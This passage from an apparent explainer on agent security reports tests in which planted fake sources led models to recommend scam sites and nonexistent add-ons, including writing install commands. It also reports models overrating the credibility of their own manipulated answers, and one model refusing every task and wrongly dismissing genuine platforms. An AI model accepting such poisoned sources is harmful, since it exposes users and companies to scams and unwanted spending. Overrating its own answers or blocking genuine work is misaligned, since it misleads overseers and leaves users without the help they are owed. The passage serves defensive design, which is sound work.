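A manipulated agent often gives no warning. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test that asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands. Between 4% and 15% of answers showed a risky shopping site, depending on the chatbot. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site and only 9% warned the shopper away. An agent's reviews of its own work are also unreliable. In Chen and colleagues' tests on consumer technology, models gave their own manipulated answers an average credibility of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate model gave them 0.30.

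The reply fails completely if the report goes straight to another agent. Suppose the manufacturer adds a purchasing agent that reads the supplier report and creates orders. The research agent still has no ordering tool, but whoever controls its conclusion can now influence the company's spending.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar case by planting three fake sources that recommended installing a nonexistent add-on for an AI agent. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the recommendation in all ten scenarios and wrote out the exact installation command. In a related test on three agent platforms, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 fake add-ons. Nobody ran the commands, but an agent with a shell could have done so immediately.

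Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every fake add-on, but its caution also made it useless for the task. When there was no attack, it failed to give a useful answer in all ten of the original scenarios, and in eight of them it wrongly dismissed the genuine platform or its add-ons.

A developer who connects two agents should therefore judge their tools as if one agent had them all. Like the form that passes between the two supplier runs, the purchasing agent's input should contain only a few fixed fields, such as a supplier number from the approved list. The number may still belong to the wrong supplier, so a person should approve each order. The approval screen should show which sources the choice depends on and whether removing any one of them would change it, because a manager who sees only a supplier's name and a price cannot notice an invented measure.
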